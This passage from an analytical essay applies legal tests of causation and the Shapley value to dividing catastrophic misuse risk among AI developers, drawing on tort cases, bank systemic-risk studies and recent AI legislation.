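Fumerton and Kress agree that the NESS test handles overdetermination better than the but-for test, but doubt that anyone can define "sufficient" without already knowing what a cause is. The natural definition is that a set of conditions is sufficient if, given the laws of nature, the result has to follow. But the laws of nature connect many things that do not cause each other. A rapid fall in a barometer may be a reliable sign of a storm without causing it, and the length of a flagpole's shadow fixes the height of the pole without causing the pole to be that tall.

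This problem affects pre-emption too. Suppose a collapsed bridge blocks a river and keeps a ship from reaching port in time. Further upriver, a second bridge has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship if the first had not. Wright says the second collapse was not a cause of the delay, because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress answer that, given the laws of nature, a blocked channel and a ship below the blockage guarantee that the ship does not arrive. By the natural definition, the second collapse is then a NESS cause.

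Wright answers that "sufficient" must mean causally sufficient, so every step between the cause and the harm must have occurred. The ship's arrival at the second bridge is one of those steps, and it never happened. Fumerton and Kress reply that this comes close to defining causation in terms of itself. The test probably does fail as a philosophical analysis for this reason. But a court can do without such an analysis, because it usually knows how fires burn houses and only needs a way to handle cases where two fires would each have been enough. Fumerton and Kress accept that the test could still be valuable for separating the factual question from the question of who should pay.

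Another objection to the NESS test is that it misses causes that work by chance. Suppose someone plants a bomb in your house that will go off when a radioactive atom with a half-life of a thousand years decays, and the atom happens to decay after five minutes. No set of conditions present beforehand was sufficient for the explosion, because the atom might have lasted for centuries. The bomb is therefore not a NESS cause, although it is a but-for cause. Counting anything that passes either test as a cause would still leave some cases out. If a neighbour had planted an ordinary bomb that would have exploded ten minutes later, the radioactive bomb would fail both tests, even though it plainly destroyed the house.

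A dangerous AI model also raises the probability of an attack without guaranteeing one, but most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing who the attackers are, what they know and how the model would answer them. Someone who knew how the year's events would unfold could apply the NESS test to them, so the objection is weaker here than in the case of the radioactive atom.

Under the NESS test, a great many things also count as causes. If a railway signalman forgets to pull a switch and two trains collide, the collision also depended on nobody checking on him. Bill Gates did not check on him, so Gates's omission is a NESS condition too. Fumerton and Kress do not think this is a serious fault, because courts look only at wrongful conduct, and Gates had no duty to watch the signalman. Similarly, an attack that used A's model would also have depended on the companies that made its chips and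 ran its data centres. The risk function leaves them out only because it was set up to compare developers.

In 2001, Jane Stapleton, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, proposed a simpler procedure called the "targeted but-for test". The court imagines removing the other factors one at a time. The defendant's act played a part if, at some point, the harm could still happen with the act but not without it. When two hunters carelessly shoot the same man, he still dies if one shot is removed but survives if both are, so each shot played a part.

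Wright objects that this procedure cannot recognise pre-emption. Suppose Bob puts poison in Mary's tea, and Dave shoots her before she drinks any. If Dave's shot is removed, Mary drinks the tea and dies, and if the poison is then removed too, she lives. The procedure would therefore count Bob's poison as a cause of her death, even though she never drank it. Stapleton added that a plaintiff may not remove a factor that had completely pre-empted the defendant's act. Wright calls this restriction circular because applying it requires already knowing which act was the real cause.

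By 2010, the two positions were closer. Stapleton now argued that contribution is the basic causal relation in law and that necessity is only its most common form. She accepted NESS as an algorithm that represents contribution. In one of her examples, all five members of a committee vote to expel someone when three votes would have been enough. Each vote is part of what brought about the expulsion, and each is necessary to a set of three votes that is sufficient for it. On either view, A and B are both causes of an attack if both their models helped bring it about.

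### When two developers leave out a safeguard

A developer's fault will often be a failure to act. When several failures would each be enough to cause the harm, they are among the hardest cases for any test of causation. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (Alabama, 1928), a rental company had failed to find or repair a car's bad brakes, and the driver negligently failed to use them and hit a pedestrian. Neither repairing the brakes nor using them would alone have prevented the accident. The court held that the company's failure was not a cause.

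Hart and Honoré give a different answer for a case that looks similar. Two switches must both be off to prevent a fire. X has a duty to turn off one and Y the other, and neither does. They expect lawyers and ordinary people to agree that both failures were causes.

Wright explains the difference by the order in which the safeguards operate. The condition of the brakes matters only once somebody presses the pedal. Nobody did, so the bad brakes had no effect. Neither switch depends on the other, so both failures count as causes. Wright admits that his first explanation of the brake case was too brief and that exchanging the two failures seemed to reverse it. David Fischer, another legal scholar, had noticed this and concluded that courts decide such cases by policy, not by facts alone. Stapleton thinks there are plausible reasons to count both failures even when one safeguard depends on the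 other. Her example is a doctor who fails to record critical information about a patient and a later doctor who fails to ask for the records. Scholars disagree about such cases.

Suppose that A and B each leave out a filter that would have stopped their models from helping with a biological weapon, and attackers get everything they need from A's model without trying B's. Both filters would have been needed to prevent the attack, just as both switches were needed to prevent the fire. But B's filter could have worked only if somebody had asked B's model for help, so it is more like the brakes that nobody used. On Wright's reasoning, A's missing filter was a cause of the attack and B's was not. If the attackers had used both models, and either alone would have been enough, both missing filters would be causes.

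B's legal position would therefore depend on which model the attackers happened to use, although B was just as careless as A. West cites the scholar Christopher Schroeder, who sees no principled reason to treat two equally negligent people differently because of luck. West defends the causation requirement mainly as a clear way to limit who can be sued. Someone assessing risk in advance has no such reason to excuse B. At that point, nobody knows which model the attackers will use, and both filters are missing.

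Courts also apply a narrower test than comparing the risk, v(S), in a world with A to the risk in one without it. In Stapleton's example, a driver hits a child at 40 miles an hour where 30 would have been reasonable. The court asks whether the extra 10 miles an hour contributed to the collision, not whether driving did. A court would likewise ask whether A's missing filter contributed to the attack. Suppose a reasonable filter would lower the risk from A's model, if A operated alone, from 9 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The missing filter could then be a cause in at most 8 of the 9 cases, because in the remaining one the attack would have succeeded with A's model even if A had taken reasonable care.

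### Asbestos, statutes and AI developers

Williams and colleagues use an asbestos analogy to warn developers that a small marginal risk may not protect them in court. A worker has worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had not been careless. Williams and colleagues write that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable. The case has the same structure as the car on the mountain. No single exposure is necessary or sufficient to cause the disease, but each is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient, so all five are NESS causes.

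In real asbestos cases, the problem has been that the cause is unknown. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services*, a man had developed mesothelioma after several employers exposed him to asbestos. Medical science could not show which exposure had started the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, could not rule out that one exposure alone was responsible, so the illness may not have been overdetermined. The judges held the employers liable because each had materially increased the risk. West thinks the result may be fair but objects that the judges gave up the ordinary requirement of causation for reasons of policy.

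This second problem could easily arise with AI. Investigators might know that attackers used either A's model or B's but be unable to tell which. Section 28 of the Restatement (Third) shifts the burden of proof to the defendants if the plaintiff sues everyone who wrongfully exposed the plaintiff to a risk and proves that at least one defendant caused the harm, but cannot reasonably prove which. Each developer would then have to show that the attackers had not used its model.

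Williams and colleagues add that a developer may be especially exposed to liability if it recognises a risk and puts safeguards in place, then weakens them because a competitor's are weak. It could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They present this liability as a real risk in principle and do not attempt a full legal analysis.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a developer's model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous damage. The definition helps determine which risks developers must assess and report, not who must pay damages. In the ordinary sense of "contribute", A's model can contribute to an attack even if B's model would also have been enough, so a but-for estimate of zero would not show that A's model falls outside the definition. It is less clear how much "materially" adds. British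 judges have used "material contribution" as a test since *Wardlaw v. Bonnington Castings*, a 1956 case about a worker who fell ill from silica dust, and West finds the phrase so vague that a judge can apply it by intuition.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the older wording. It covered harm that a model had "caused or materially enabled". If another person had inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a "substantial factor" in it, the phrase from *Anderson*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

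Three recent papers on AI and causation concern agents, users and supply chains more than rival developers with interchangeable models. *AUDITA* (2026) uses the NESS test to trace harm in systems of several AI agents and represents an omission as the absence of something that a duty required. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability can establish a duty of care without settling how to divide fault between a developer and a user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that liability requires a but-for cause, which is hard to prove when many actors help supply an AI system. By contrast, a proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what a single company could pay.

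### From verdicts to probabilities

A court decides, yes or no, whether a defendant caused a harm that has already happened. The same legal test can give a probability in advance if we consider every way the coming year could go and apply the test to each catastrophe. A developer's risk is then the total probability of the catastrophes it would be a cause of.

Suppose that the attackers in the three-developer example would use the models of both A and B, and that either model would be enough, as with the merged fires. A and B are then both NESS causes of any biological attack, and C is the only cause of the other catastrophe. The risks attributed to A, B and C under the NESS test are therefore 9, 9 and 3 in 1,000. These add up to 21 in 1,000, while the but-for estimates add up to 3 and the total risk is 12.

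The sum of 21 correctly counts each catastrophe once for every developer that causes it, so it does not measure the total risk. Dividing 21 by the 12 catastrophes gives an average of 1.75 causes per catastrophe. Under the NESS test, every catastrophe that would not have happened without the developers has at least one developer as a cause, so the developers' figures can never add up to less than the total.

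In this example, the NESS figures equal the standalone risks, but they don't always. The next table compares this example's sums with those for an attack that needs two models and also has a probability of 9 in 1,000.

| Case (chances per 1,000) | Total risk | Sum of but-for figures | Sum of standalone risks | Sum of NESS figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone suffices, and C creates a separate hazard | 12 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
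| The attack needs both D's model and E's | 9 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| The attack needs any two of three models, and the attackers use all three | 9 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

In the last case, each developer could truthfully report that its model is harmless alone and adds nothing to the danger from the other two. Only the NESS figures show that all three developers are involved.

The sums change if attackers use only one model. Once A's model has given them what they need, B's plays no part, so B is pre-empted. Each catastrophe then has exactly one actual cause, and the probabilities of being that cause add up to 12. If the attackers are equally likely to choose A or B, the figures are 4.5, 4.5 and 3. If three quarters of them would choose A, the figures are 6.75, 2.25 and 3. If a third of the attackers used both models even though either would be enough, the sum would be 15.

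So one causal figure does add up to the total, but it depends on the attackers' habits as well as on what each developer does. If attackers came to prefer B's model, A's figure would fall and B's would rise by the same amount, even though neither model had changed. Calculating the figure would require predicting which of two equally useful models a small group of attackers would choose, and that choice might depend on little more than which model is better known.

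## The Shapley value as a way to divide shared risk

The Shapley value also adds up to the total risk, and calculating it does not require guessing which of two equally useful models the attackers will choose. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. Applied to risk, a developer's Shapley value is its order-of-entry increment, averaged over every order in which the developers could have entered. The three-developer example has six such orders.

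| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Every row sums to 12, so the averages do too. A comes before B in half of the orders and adds 9 in each of them.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical with more developers. But the risk that a developer adds depends only on who is already there, not on the order in which they came. It is therefore enough to go through the sets S that leave out developer i, and to weight each one by the fraction of orders in which exactly those developers come before i:

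Shapley value of i = sum over all such S of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of developers, s is the number in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The developers in S can arrive in s! orders, and those who come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. For A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. A's value is therefore 9/3 + 0/6 + 9/6 + 0/3 = 4.5.

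The sum that gives A's Shapley value includes both its standalone risk of 9 and its but-for estimate of 0. If the risk function is submodular, a developer's standalone risk is the most it can add and its but-for estimate is the least, so its Shapley value always lies between them. D and E, whose models are dangerous only together, each have a standalone risk of 0, a but-for estimate of 9 and a Shapley value of 4.5.

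### The conditions behind the formula

Averaging over imaginary orders may seem arbitrary, because real developers arrived in one known order. A better argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule meets all four of these conditions for every possible risk function:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two developers who would add the same risk to any group of the others have equal shares.
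- A developer that adds no risk to any group has a share of zero.
- If the total consists of separate risks, a developer's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the separate risks. This condition is called additivity.

These conditions are enough to solve the three-developer example without listing any orders. C adds nothing to the biological risk, so its share of that risk is zero. A and B are interchangeable, so each has a share of 4.5. Only C adds to the other risk, so C's share of it is all 3. By additivity, the shares of the total risk are 4.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 3 for C.

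The general proof works in a similar way. Any risk function can be built by adding and subtracting simple hazards, each of which requires every member of some group. The first three conditions divide each simple hazard equally among the members of its group. For example, a hazard that either A or B could cause is a hazard that requires A, plus one that requires B, minus one that requires both. If each has a probability of 9 in 1,000, A's share is 9 + 0 − 4.5 = 4.5 in 1,000. A risk function can be broken down like this in only one way, so additivity leaves only one possible set of shares.

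Ferey and Dehez think the conditions suit the law of damages. The defendants together pay exactly what the victim lost, a person who contributed nothing pays nothing, and people who contributed equally pay the same. Additivity matters when a harm has several parts. Suppose polluters A and B destroy one fish farm on a lake, and B and C destroy another. Under an additive rule, each polluter pays the same total whether the court settles the two claims together or separately.

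Additivity is probably the most disputed of the conditions. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reject it for the causes of a single past event. They argue that combining two situations creates a new causal structure, and that we have no reason to expect its shares to follow from those in the original two.

This objection is weaker when dividing a risk, because the probability that either of two mutually exclusive catastrophes occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Additivity is also useful when an analyst cannot tell which of two risk functions is correct, because each developer's share under the averaged function is the average of its shares under the two.

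One can also derive the Shapley value without assuming additivity. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) relies on a proof that Peyton Young published in 1985. Young kept the conditions that the shares sum to the total and that equal parties get equal shares. He added only that a party's share must not fall if the amount it adds to each group has not fallen. Any other rule that meets the first two conditions will therefore sometimes lower a developer's share even though that developer adds at least as much risk to every group as before.

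### When the shares differ from but-for estimates

In *Shapley values* (2019), Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which Sempere puts at 10 million units. Each person's but-for harm is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway, but their Shapley value is 1 million units, a tenth of the damage. The same reasoning gives Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for inventing calculus, although either would have done it without the other.

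The contributions overlap completely in these cases, but only partly in the earlier model, where each of N developers has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe. Since p is the same for every developer, each one's Shapley value is the total risk divided by N.

| Ten independent developers | Total risk | But-for estimate of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1% | 0.996% | 0.099% | 0.100% |
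| p = 10% | 65.1% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| p = 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% |

If p is far below 1/N, it is unlikely that more than one developer would cause a catastrophe, so both measures are close to p. If p is far above 1/N, a catastrophe is nearly certain with or without any one developer, so the Shapley value is close to 1/N and the but-for estimate is close to zero.

So which of the two measures a developer reports hardly matters when the risks are small and independent, but it matters a great deal if the developers share a flaw. In the earlier case of five developers with a shared risk of 4% and an independent risk of 0.2% each, the but-for estimate for each developer is 0.19% and the Shapley value is 0.99%.

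### Degrees of causation in law

The NESS test classifies each defendant as a cause or not, but a court that finds several causes may still need to decide how much each should pay. Ferey and Dehez imagine three firms that carelessly pour a chemical into a salmon pond. The fish die if the pond contains more than 75 units. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. The fish would have survived without firm 1, but they would still have died if only firm 2 or only firm 3 had been absent. Firm 1 is therefore the only but-for cause, although all three firms are NESS causes.

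Firm 1 completes a lethal dose unless it comes first in the order, so its Shapley value is two thirds of the damage. Firm 2 completes the dose only in the order 1, 2, 3, and firm 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2, so each has a Shapley value of one sixth. Any two of the three people who leaned on the parked car pushed hard enough to move it, so each person's share is one third.

Braham and van Hees also start from the NESS test but prefer another measure. For each person, they count the sets of acts that would have been enough to cause the harm, but would not have been enough without that person's act. The person's degree of causation is this count divided by the sum of everyone's counts. This is a version of the Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

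They first consider counting only minimal sets, in which every act is necessary, but find that this gives unreasonable results. Their example is a committee of five that passes a motion if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. Member 1 can pass the motion alone but belongs to only one minimal set, while each of the others belongs to three.

| Measure | Pond: firm 1 | Pond: each other firm | Committee: member 1 | Committee: each other member |
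|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting minimal sets | 50% | 25% | 8% | 23% |
| Measure preferred by Braham and van Hees | 60% | 20% | 48% | 13% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 60% | 10% |

Some philosophers doubt that there is any true degree of causation for these measures to capture. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, 2025) point out that rival theories give very different results, and that it is unclear why one should be preferred. They think people can assign different amounts of blame without degrees of causation. If two people dump toxic waste in a lake and nearly all of one person's waste evaporates, the other is more to blame because they caused more pollution, and there is no need to add that they were also more of a cause.

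This solution works for a lake because each person's pollution is a separate amount. It does not work for the attack in the three-developer example, because no part of the attack belongs to A alone. But the objection is still a reason not to describe 4.5 in 1,000 as the risk that A "really" causes. It is safer to defend the Shapley value as a rule for dividing a total, which people can accept or reject based on its four conditions.

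### Fault and the weighted value

The ordinary Shapley value does not account for fault. If A had been reckless and B careful, but their models were equally dangerous, each would still be assigned 4.5. The weighted Shapley value drops the requirement of equal treatment and gives each party a weight, which can reflect how much it was at fault.

Ferey and Dehez find the same logic in the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, which divides damages in two steps. A court first separates the harm into parts according to who caused each, then divides each part among those who caused it according to their responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this method gives a weighted Shapley value when injuries follow one after another.

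The English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001) illustrates the calculation. Mrs Webb, who worked for the bank, fell on its badly maintained forecourt. Doctors employed by a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, a total of £81,947, and the trust responsible for the remaining £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have paid £109,949 and the trust £56,004.

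Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if no individual or group pays less than the damage they would have caused alone, or more than the damage they added to what the others would have caused. Every weighted Shapley value respects these limits when injuries follow one another, as in Mrs Webb's case.

Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that no division respects both limits when two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house. The same is true of A and B. A alone would create a biological risk of 9, so its share should be at least 9. But A adds nothing to B's risk, so its share should also be at most 0. A's Shapley value of 4.5 breaks both limits. The legal argument for the Shapley value is therefore much weaker for interchangeable models than for a fall followed by bad medical advice.

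In the usual weighted formula, a party with a larger weight is more likely to come late in the order. This increases its share if the last to arrive completes the harm, as the hospital trust did, but reduces it if the first to arrive is enough to cause the harm. Suppose A is three times as much at fault as B and so has a weight of 75%. The usual formula would give A only 2.25 of the biological risk and B 6.75. To make the more careless developer bear more, one has to reverse the orders, so that a larger weight makes an early arrival more likely. A then gets 6.75 and B 2.25.

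### Dividing the risk of a banking crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had a problem similar to dividing AI risk. They cared about the whole banking system but could set rules only for individual banks. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) proposed using the Shapley value to divide the risk of a crisis among banks. They measured this risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes and calculated it for every possible group of banks.

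In their results, a bank's share of the risk rises faster than its size. One of their hypothetical systems has three large banks, which make up 40% of the system, and 25 small ones. Each large bank is a little over five times as big as a small one but has about 18 times the share of the risk, because large banks contribute disproportionately to the most extreme losses. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, later proved that, all else equal, the share rises more than proportionally with size.

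Tarashev and colleagues also applied the method to 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. The largest institution had the largest share of the risk, but the fourth-largest share belonged to one of the smallest, which was also the least exposed to shocks that affected all of them. Its share was high because it was comparatively likely to fail. No single characteristic, such as size, was a fully satisfactory substitute for the calculation.

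One of their findings would not carry over to AI developers. In another invented system, ten banks became more exposed to a shock that all banks shared, while each bank's own chance of failing stayed the same. The ten banks' combined share of the risk rose from 44% to about 60%, because losses add up when banks fail together. But a catastrophe that any one developer could cause does not become larger if two of them would have caused it. Five developers with independent risks of 1% have Shapley values of 0.98% each. If each developer's 1% comes entirely from a flaw they all share, the total risk falls from about 4.9% to 1%, and each value falls to 0.2%. The result could be different if the measure included the damage from a catastrophe and not just its probability.

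How the risk should be divided also depends on the purpose. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions*, compare two ways of applying the Shapley value. The first measures how much risk a bank adds to every possible group of banks, and they recommend it for setting rules such as capital requirements. The second measures how large a part the bank plays in the system's worst losses. They recommend it for setting fair insurance premiums, but think it distorts how much a bank contributes to the risk.

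A similar choice arises in dividing the risk between A and B. An insurer that pays only when attackers have used A's model needs to know how often they would choose it. In the earlier case where three quarters of attackers preferred A, that was 6.75 in 1,000. A regulator may have good reason to treat the two developers equally, whatever the attackers prefer.

Both bank studies treat the system as a collection of institutions and divide its losses among them. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison) instead uses a generalised Shapley value to measure the danger that one bank's losses push the whole system's losses over a critical threshold. This is closer to the AI case, where the question is usually whether a catastrophe happens at all.

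### Why it is a poor guide to action

For A and D, the Shapley value equals the equal share of 4.5, so it is just as poor a guide to how much risk withdrawing a model would remove. Withdrawing A alone would remove none of the risk, while withdrawing D would remove all 9.

Sempere nevertheless argues that people should try to maximise their Shapley values. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give away. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each has a but-for benefit of 15 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so the joint project looks better to both. But each has a Shapley value of only 7.5 in the joint project, compared with 10 in a separate one. If they maximise their Shapley values, they will choose the separate projects, which produce 20 units of benefit in total instead of 15.

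This works if Alice and Bob are both still free to choose. But suppose Bob has already given his money to the joint project and cannot take it back. If Alice compares 7.5 with 10, she will fund her own project, and the total benefit will be 10 instead of 15. Parfit found this mistake in using equal shares to decide which rescue mission to join.

A fuller calculation can avoid the mistake. In Parfit's first mission, four others can save the hundred miners without you. If the calculation includes what every smaller group of the five could have achieved, including your option of saving ten people alone, your Shapley value is 26 lives if you join and 28 if you go elsewhere. Going elsewhere then correctly has the higher value.

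However, the two calculations differ only in the total number of lives the five people save, which is 100 if you join and 110 if you don't. The difference of 2 in your Shapley value is a fifth of the difference of 10 in the total. The Shapley value leads to the right choice here only because it reflects the difference between the totals, which anyone could compare without dividing them.

### Who counts as a party

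A's Shapley value also depends on which parties are included in the calculation. Suppose a fourth developer enters with a model identical to A's. Three developers now share the biological risk equally, so A's value falls from 4.5 to 3 even though the total risk and A's model have not changed.

Adding chip makers or attackers to the calculation can change the shares even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose one chip maker supplies all three developers, and none of them could operate without it. The chip maker is then in the same position as firm 1 in the pond example, and its share of the biological risk is two thirds, or 6. The chip maker and C are each assigned half of C's risk.

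| Parties in the calculation | A | B | C | Added party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | |
| With a fourth developer, identical to A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With a chip maker that all three need | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| With the biological attackers as one party | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 12, so requiring the shares to add up does not help to choose between the rows. A could cut its reported share by two thirds just by persuading whoever does the calculation to include its supplier.

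Sempere finds the same effect in a vaccination programme. A state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. Both are necessary for the additional vaccinations, so the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If the calculation treats the government as ten separate agencies that are all necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000.

The purpose of the calculation often determines which parties to include. A regulator that wants frontier developers to pay for a shared safety programme already has a list of frontier developers. A court would normally leave out a chip maker that did nothing wrong. The resulting figure is A's share among the parties included, not among everyone who made the catastrophe possible, so anyone who publishes it should list those parties.

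Another remedy is to apply the Shapley value twice, first to groups of parties and then within each group. If the ten government agencies form one group, the charity's share returns to 250,000 however many agencies there are. But someone still has to choose the groups. If A and B formed one group and the fourth developer was a group by itself, the fourth developer would have 4.5 of the biological risk, and A and B would have 2.25 each.

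Mergers cause a related problem. In an example from Braham and van Hees, three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and each toxin alone would kill the fish. Each firm's share is a third. If one firm buys another and dumps both toxins, counting by firm gives the two remaining firms half each, although the river contains the same toxins. Braham and van Hees solve this by counting actions instead of firms. Dumping each toxin then has a share of a third, so the merged firm has two thirds.

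For AI, this would mean calculating a value for each model and adding up the values of each company's models. A company could no longer reduce its share by buying a competitor. But the result would depend on what counts as one model. If A released three versions of its model and B released one, all equally useful to the attackers, A's share of the biological risk would be 6.75 and B's 2.25. That might be fair if every version gave attackers another opportunity, but not if the versions differed only in name.

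These remedies also don't stop each share from shrinking as more developers enter. With ninety interchangeable models from ninety developers, each developer's share of the biological risk would be 0.1 in 1,000. This still improves on the but-for estimate because a reader who has all ninety shares can add them up to get the total of 9 in 1,000, whereas the but-for estimate falls to zero as soon as there are two such developers.

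### Developers that make others safer

A developer that reduces the risk from others can have a negative Shapley value, but the risk it adds itself can outweigh that reduction. Suppose again that B's biological risk is 9 with A's safety research and would be 12 without it. Suppose also that A's own model could support the attack, with a standalone risk of 9. A then adds 9 if it arrives before B and −3 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. B adds 12 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so its value is 6. A's but-for estimate is −3, which by itself would make A look entirely beneficial.

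If A's own model posed no danger, A would add either 0 or −3, and its Shapley value would be −1.5. B's would be 10.5, which is more than the total biological risk of 9 with both developers operating. B's model would create a risk of 12 if A were not there, and only A's research prevents this, so B's share may be fairer than it seems.

The Shapley calculation is therefore more sensible than Parfit's set principle for a developer that both creates and reduces risk, because the set principle gives the developer no credit for the reduction. The calculation's weakness is that nobody can observe what B's risk would be without A's research, and A has an interest in claiming that it would be high. If reports listed the risk from A's models separately from the reduction A claims, readers could accept the first figure even if they doubted the second.

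### The number of estimates it needs

In general, the Shapley value requires an estimate of v(S) for every set of developers. There are eight sets for three developers, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. Only one set, the one containing all developers, describes the actual world. Sampling the orders of arrival, as Ferguson and colleagues did for stroke, saves computing time, but the analyst still needs a model of what would happen in worlds that nobody has observed.

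Ferey and Dehez note that the problem is much smaller for a chain of injuries, where a court needs only one number per defendant and can often observe it directly. Asbestos exposure is harder because removing one employer does not stop later employers from increasing the risk. For asbestos, Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiologists' models of how the probability of disease depends on exposure, but there is no comparable data on AI catastrophes.

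The Shapley value is easier to calculate when some developers are similar. Tarashev and colleagues suggest placing banks in a few broad categories, partly to reduce the amount of calculation. If twenty developers belonged to three types, with five, five and ten members, and members of the same type were interchangeable, the risk would depend only on how many of each type were operating, leaving 6 × 6 × 11 = 396 values to estimate instead of more than a million.

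If all the developers are interchangeable, each one's Shapley value is an equal share of the total risk. An analyst who accepts that A and B are equally dangerous can therefore calculate their Shapley values from the total without knowing how many attackers would switch from one model to the other. In the earlier case where one in five would not switch, A's but-for estimate was 0.9 and its standalone risk was 8.1, and the average of the two is still 4.5.

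This is an advantage over the but-for estimate, which depends heavily on how many attackers would switch. But in such a case, dividing the total risk by the number of developers gives the same answer as the Shapley value. The full calculation is most useful when developers differ and their risks overlap in complicated ways, but the estimates it needs are also hardest to make in those cases.

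## Proportional shares and what they are proportional to

A proportional rule needs far fewer estimates than the Shapley value. An analyst picks a quantity to measure for each developer, such as its number of users, and divides the total risk in the same proportions:

share of developer i = total risk × (i's amount ÷ the sum of all developers' amounts)

Dividing the total risk among ten developers in proportion to some quantity takes ten measurements of that quantity and an estimate of the total, instead of a risk estimate for each of the 1,024 possible sets of developers. The shares add up to the total whatever the quantity is, even if it is unrelated to risk, such as the number of letters in each company's name. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the shares are reasonable, which depends entirely on the quantity.

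| What the shares are proportional to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers (equal division) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standalone risk (9, 9 and 3) | 5.14 | 5.14 | 1.71 |
| But-for estimate (0, 0 and 3) | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Standalone risk, with each hazard divided separately | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Dividing the total risk in proportion to standalone risk assigns too little to C, which is the only source of its hazard. The standalone risks sum to 21, and scaling them to the total of 12 shrinks all three by the same factor, although only those of A and B overlap. A and B together receive 10.29 for a hazard of 9, and the extra 1.29 is risk that C creates. Dividing in proportion to but-for estimates assigns too much to C, because it gives C the whole biological risk, to which C contributes nothing.

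Both errors disappear if the analyst divides the risk from each hazard separately. A and B then split the 9 equally and C bears its own 3. These are also the Shapley values, but the two rules differ when developers' standalone risks are unequal. Suppose B's model could support only a third of the attacks that A's could, so B's standalone risk is 3 and the biological total is still 9. The proportional rule gives A 6.75 and B 2.25, while the Shapley values are 7.5 and 1.5.

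### A drug with 200 makers

Courts have divided harms in this way when a victim could not prove who was responsible. The best-known example concerns DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell sued several drug companies, alleging that her mother had taken DES and that it had caused Sindell's tumour decades later. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and she could not show which one had made her mother's.

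California already had a rule from a simpler case in 1948, when its judges held two careless hunters each liable for a man's whole injury because nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. But both hunters were in court, and only five of the DES makers were before the judges in Sindell's appeal. If every maker was equally likely to be the source, the chance that it was one of those five was only about 2.5%.

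In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California divided liability by sales instead of by the number of companies. Sindell's lawyers said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES on the market. The court held that if a plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each would owe a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the DES that injured the plaintiff. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

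Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. That is true of any single case, but the errors roughly cancel over many cases. If 1,000 women sued, a company with a tenth of the market would pay each of them a tenth of her damages. That is about what it would pay to compensate in full the 100 women its own product had injured. The majority relied on this when it wrote that each maker's liability would approximate the harm its own drug had done.

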